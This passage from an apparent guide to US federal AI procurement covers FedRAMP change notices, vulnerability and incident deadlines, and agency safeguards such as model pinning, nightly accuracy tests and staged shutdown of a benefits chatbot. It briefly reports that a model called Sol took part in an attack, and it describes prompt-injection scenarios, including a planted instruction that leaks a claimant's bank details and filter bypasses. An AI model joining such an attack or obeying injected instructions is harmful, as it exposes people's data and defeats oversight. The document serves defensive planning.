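Under the Consolidated Rules, adding GPT-5.6 to an approved service looks like a clear example of an adaptive change. If OpenAI finished the change on 10 July, it had until 24 July to notify agencies. That deadline fell three days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. But those rules were still optional for existing services, and OpenAI's certification came from the 20x pilot, which had its own change rules. Providers send these notices to FedRAMP and their agency customers and do not have to publish them, so outsiders can't easily check what OpenAI sent.

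It is debatable whether such a notice should have mentioned the attack. An adaptive notice must summarise any new risks from the change, and by 21 July OpenAI knew that Sol had taken part. OpenAI could answer that the tests ran without the safeguards used on its commercial service, so they did not reveal a risk to agencies. The incident rules would not have required OpenAI to report the attack, because they cover harm to federal customer data and OpenAI said there was none. An agency could therefore have learned about the attack from the news while its staff were already using the model.

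FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, criticised some companies' approach to security at a conference on 23 July and told them, "I don't want you in the federal marketplace". Nextgov/FCW presents this as a message to AI developers, while SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026) says he was discussing companies that claimed they couldn't afford to fix dangerous flaws within days. Neither article reports any action against OpenAI's certification. A source familiar with the matter told Nextgov/FCW that certifications apply to the listed cloud service, which explains how a new model could be added to it without a new certification.

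No other federal body had to approve the model first. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official says that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies" and that testing with government experts is voluntary.

The attack provides little evidence about how Sol would answer a question on part-time earnings. In the benefits assistant, the model can't run programs or browse the internet, and the lookup tool returns only a few fields. The attack matters more to an agency that lets the same model write and run code on its network. That agency would have good reason to review its ATO, even though the host's certification had not changed.

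### Fast updates under an old approval

GPT-5.6 took much longer to reach the government regions of the large cloud platforms. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) dates the two models' arrival in GovCloud to 24 August, 46 days after the public release, and Azure Government followed on 9 September. The delay gave agencies on those platforms time to learn about the attack before they could use the models, but it kept them on older models, which FedRAMP wants to avoid.

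New models can also be safer. Claude Opus 5 resisted prompt injection better than its predecessor, so an agency that refused every update would keep the weaker model until the host retired it. However, a newer model may be better on average but worse at the task an agency uses it for, as the mixed results for Opus 5.5 suggest.

Notifying an agency after a model change is therefore reasonable when the agency controls which version it uses, because it can read the notice, test the new model and then switch. It works poorly when the host controls the switch, as it may with a finished chatbot. FedRAMP could fix much of this problem by requiring hosts to keep the previous model available for several weeks after the notice. Its change rules don't require this, so an agency that needs that time should put it in the contract.

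### New models for the military

The Defense Department has reportedly set a target of deploying new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. ChatGPT Mil missed that target. It opened on 31 August with a GPT-5.4 model, 53 days after the GPT-5.6 models became public.

The 30-day target could also conflict with FedRAMP's notice periods. If a new model counts as an adaptive change, the provider gives notice afterwards, so the notice causes no delay. But if the new model also involves using federal customer data in a new way, the provider must give 30 business days' notice, which takes about six weeks. It could then meet the target only by sending its plans to agencies before the public release, when it may still want to keep them secret.

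Even after a host notifies FedRAMP of a new model, the model may still not be acceptable for military data, because DISA grants a separate provisional authorisation. In June, AWS announced IL4 and IL5 approval for particular model families. A mission owner should confirm that the authorisation covers the new model, then test it on the unit's own task. The injection exercise planned for the benefits assistant takes two weeks, so a similar one would use about half of a 30-day target before any fixes.

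### Deadlines for fixing vulnerabilities

The software around a model also changes after approval, because researchers and attackers keep finding flaws in it. On 10 June 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which issues binding security orders to civilian agencies, released directive BOD 26-04. According to CISA (2026), agencies must fix high-risk flaws quickly and may defer lower-risk ones. The directive does not bind contractors, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, but CISA told agencies to review their contracts with companies that run systems for them.

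FedRAMP (2026) responded by bringing forward its own vulnerability rules from June 2027 to 7 December 2026. It said the monthly scanning that most Rev5 services relied on was no longer enough. A service that misses the December date may keep its certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective action plan, and FedRAMP will tell all agencies about the plan. FedRAMP says it will revoke the certification after that.

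Under the new rules, providers rate each flaw from N0 to N5 by its likely effect on agencies. N5 means a debilitating effect on more than one agency, such as exposure of most of their data. N4 means a debilitating effect on one agency, or a disruptive effect on several. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) sets time limits based on this rating, and FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) sets how long providers have to determine the rating. These are the limits for flaws that attackers could probably exploit from the internet.

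| Class | Time to rate a flaw | Time to reduce an N5 flaw | Time to reduce an N4 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 7 days | 4 days | 8 days |
| C | 5 days | 2 days | 4 days |
| D | 2 days | 12 hours | 2 days |

The second period starts when the first ends, so a Class C provider could take a week to deal with the worst kind of flaw and still be on time. In that week, it only has to reduce the flaw's rating, not remove the flaw. The limits are also recommendations, since FedRAMP wrote that providers *should* meet them, so the rule is much less firm than the warning Waterman gave in defending it.

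FedRAMP's definition of a vulnerability covers any attribute of software that could help someone defeat the controls protecting information, which is broad enough to include a model's weakness to prompt injection. The weakness would also count as reachable from the internet, even if the model has no internet connection, because an attacker's text can arrive in a question or an uploaded letter.

FedRAMP says the simplest way to protect a vulnerable component is to filter out harmful input before it arrives, and that the flaw then no longer counts as internet-reachable. This makes sense for database injection but works badly for prompt injection, because researchers have bypassed most prompt injection filters with attacks designed for them. A host could therefore install a filter, move the flaw to a later deadline and remain vulnerable.

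No developer has a complete fix for prompt injection, and providers must label any vulnerability that stays open for more than 192 days as accepted and explain why in their reports. The agency should look for prompt injection among the accepted vulnerabilities of its model service. If it isn't listed, the host may not be treating it as a vulnerability. If it is listed with a low rating, the host may be assuming a chatbot without access to case files, because it can't see what each customer has connected. FedRAMP recommends that agencies generally review only accepted vulnerabilities rated above N2, so a low rating could lead the agency to skip this one.

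### What a provider must report, and how fast

FedRAMP used to require providers to report every incident within one hour, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Proposes Major Overhaul of Incident Reporting Requirements, Solicits Feedback* (2026). FedRAMP acknowledges in *Initial Outcome of RFC-0031 Updated Incident Communications Procedures* (2026) that most providers were not properly following the old procedures. The new rules cover fewer incidents and vary the deadline.

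A provider must now report an incident if it affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. It doesn't have to report an outage alone. FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication* sets the time limits for the first report, using a scale from N1 to N5 much like the one for vulnerabilities.

| Class | N3 to N5 | N2 | N1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (recommended) | 6 hours | 1 business day | 1 business day |
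| B | 6 hours | 1 business day | 1 business day |
| C | 1 hour | 24 hours | 1 business day |
| D | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour |

The provider then sends updates until it resolves the incident. For the most serious incidents, updates are due every three hours in Class D, every six hours in Class C and every business day in Class B.

Suppose a fault at a Class C host exposes one claimant's file to another customer. FedRAMP rates an incident N2 if it compromises an extremely limited amount and type of data, so the host must make its first report within 24 hours. If the host has not rated the incident, it must assume N5 and report within an hour, which gives it a good reason to investigate quickly. However, these deadlines start only once the host has identified the incident as reportable, and FedRAMP requires that evaluation "promptly" but sets no time limit.

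Davis Wright Tremaine notes that providers no longer have to report a merely potential loss of data. Serious flaws that remain open are a partial exception, because FedRAMP recommends that Class C and D providers treat an exploitable, internet-reachable flaw rated N4 or N5 as a reportable incident until they reduce it to N3. A host that learns of a reliable way to extract other customers' conversations should therefore report it even if nobody has used it.

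Existing services don't have to follow these rules until 1 January 2027, with the same grace periods as for the change rules. Until then, some providers will use older procedures. Under FedRAMP's *Incident Communications Procedures*, companies in the first 20x pilot had a year after authorisation to comply fully, while those in the second only had to show significant progress before applying. The agency should therefore ask a pilot-certified host how it would report an incident today.

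### Whether an injection or a run of false answers counts

The legal definition of an incident is broader than FedRAMP's definition of a reportable one. The legal definition covers anything that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system, as well as violations of law, security policies and acceptable use policies. The table applies both definitions to the benefits assistant. However, FedRAMP has not published examples for chatbots, and a lawyer could dispute several rows.

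| Event | An incident in law? | Must the host report it to FedRAMP? |
|---|---|---|
| A planted instruction sends a claimant's bank details to a stranger | Yes | Yes if the host's own service failed, but uncertain if the agency's application allowed it |
| A visitor tricks the assistant into writing a rude poem | Probably, as a breach of the acceptable use policy | No, because no federal customer data is affected |
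| An intruder changes a deadline in the retrieval store | Yes | Only if the intruder got in through the host's service |
| The model misstates a deadline to 4,000 people, with no tampering | Probably not | No |
| The host loads a faulty model by mistake, and answers get worse for every agency | Uncertain, because nobody acted without authority | Probably not, unless the fault exposes or alters agency data |

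In the first row, the host may not know that anything went wrong, because it sees a normal request and a normal reply. Only the agency can tell that the bank details belonged to someone else. The agency must report the leak through its own federal channels and should also tell the host, since the same attack might work on other customers.

The misstated deadline could harm more people than the leaked bank details, but it fits neither definition well. Nobody attacked the system, and the correct deadline is still in the retrieval store. The false answer may not count as federal customer data, because neither the agency nor its users supplied it to the service. The agency should write its own definition of an accuracy incident. It might open an investigation whenever staff confirm one wrong answer that could cause someone to lose a benefit, or three wrong answers to the same question in a week.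 The head of benefits should receive the incident report, because the security team may have no duty to act on it.

### A routine for the agency

FedRAMP recommends that agencies use a shared inbox for its communications, so that a warning about a new model doesn't go unread in a former employee's account. Each notice should go to the person who manages the chatbot as well as to the security office, because security staff may not see why an added model matters.

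The agency should pin the model, which means asking for an exact dated version instead of the newest one. The ATO can then name that version, and moving to another requires a decision under the agency's change controls. When notice of a new model arrives, staff rerun the launch tests on it and compare the two sets of results. They should start soon, because the host will eventually retire the old version. If a finished chatbot doesn't allow pinning, the agency can ask for advance notice in the contract or limit the product to tasks where a changed answer does little harm.

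Pinning keeps the model the same, but the host can still change its filters or the software that runs the model. The host's checks may not reveal how those changes affect the model's answers. A 20x Class C provider must check its machines at least every three days, and a Rev5 provider in the same class at least every month. But FedRAMP's examples of "drift" are changes to settings, software, privileges, running processes and availability, not changes in a model's answers.

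A small nightly test can help the agency notice when a change makes the assistant less accurate. The agency could draw 50 questions at random from a bank of several hundred whose answers ordinary software can check, such as dates and amounts. If staff investigated whenever the assistant got three or more wrong, a normal error rate of 1% would cause a false alarm about one night in 70. If a change raised the error rate to 5%, the test would have a 46% chance of catching it on any one night and about a 95% chance over five nights. The test would miss subtler problems, including mistakes in explanations that software can't grade.

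Staff should also watch the live logs for sudden changes. A jump in refused case lookups may mean that someone is probing the system, and a rise in blocked links may mean that an injection attempt is reaching the model. More refusals could mean that the host has tightened its filter. Staff can also learn from the phone line, where callers may mention what the chatbot told them.

The agency also needs a way to switch the assistant off in stages. Turning off the lookup tool would limit version 2 to general answers while staff investigate a possible leak. Turning off the model would leave visitors with a search box, the official pages and a phone number. The agency could also switch to another model it has already tested, which could be useful even when nothing is wrong with the assistant. In June 2026, according to Axios, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's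 models, which essentially forced the company to withdraw them from the market.

Each of these switches should work without a new software release, and the person on call at night should have the authority to use them. Staff should practise using them every quarter and record how long it takes. They should also check that switching off the assistant doesn't delete the logs, which they will need to find out who received a wrong answer. The agency can write to claimants who had signed in to version 2. For the anonymous visitors to version 1, it can only post a correction on the page and accept late claims from people who relied on the wrong date.
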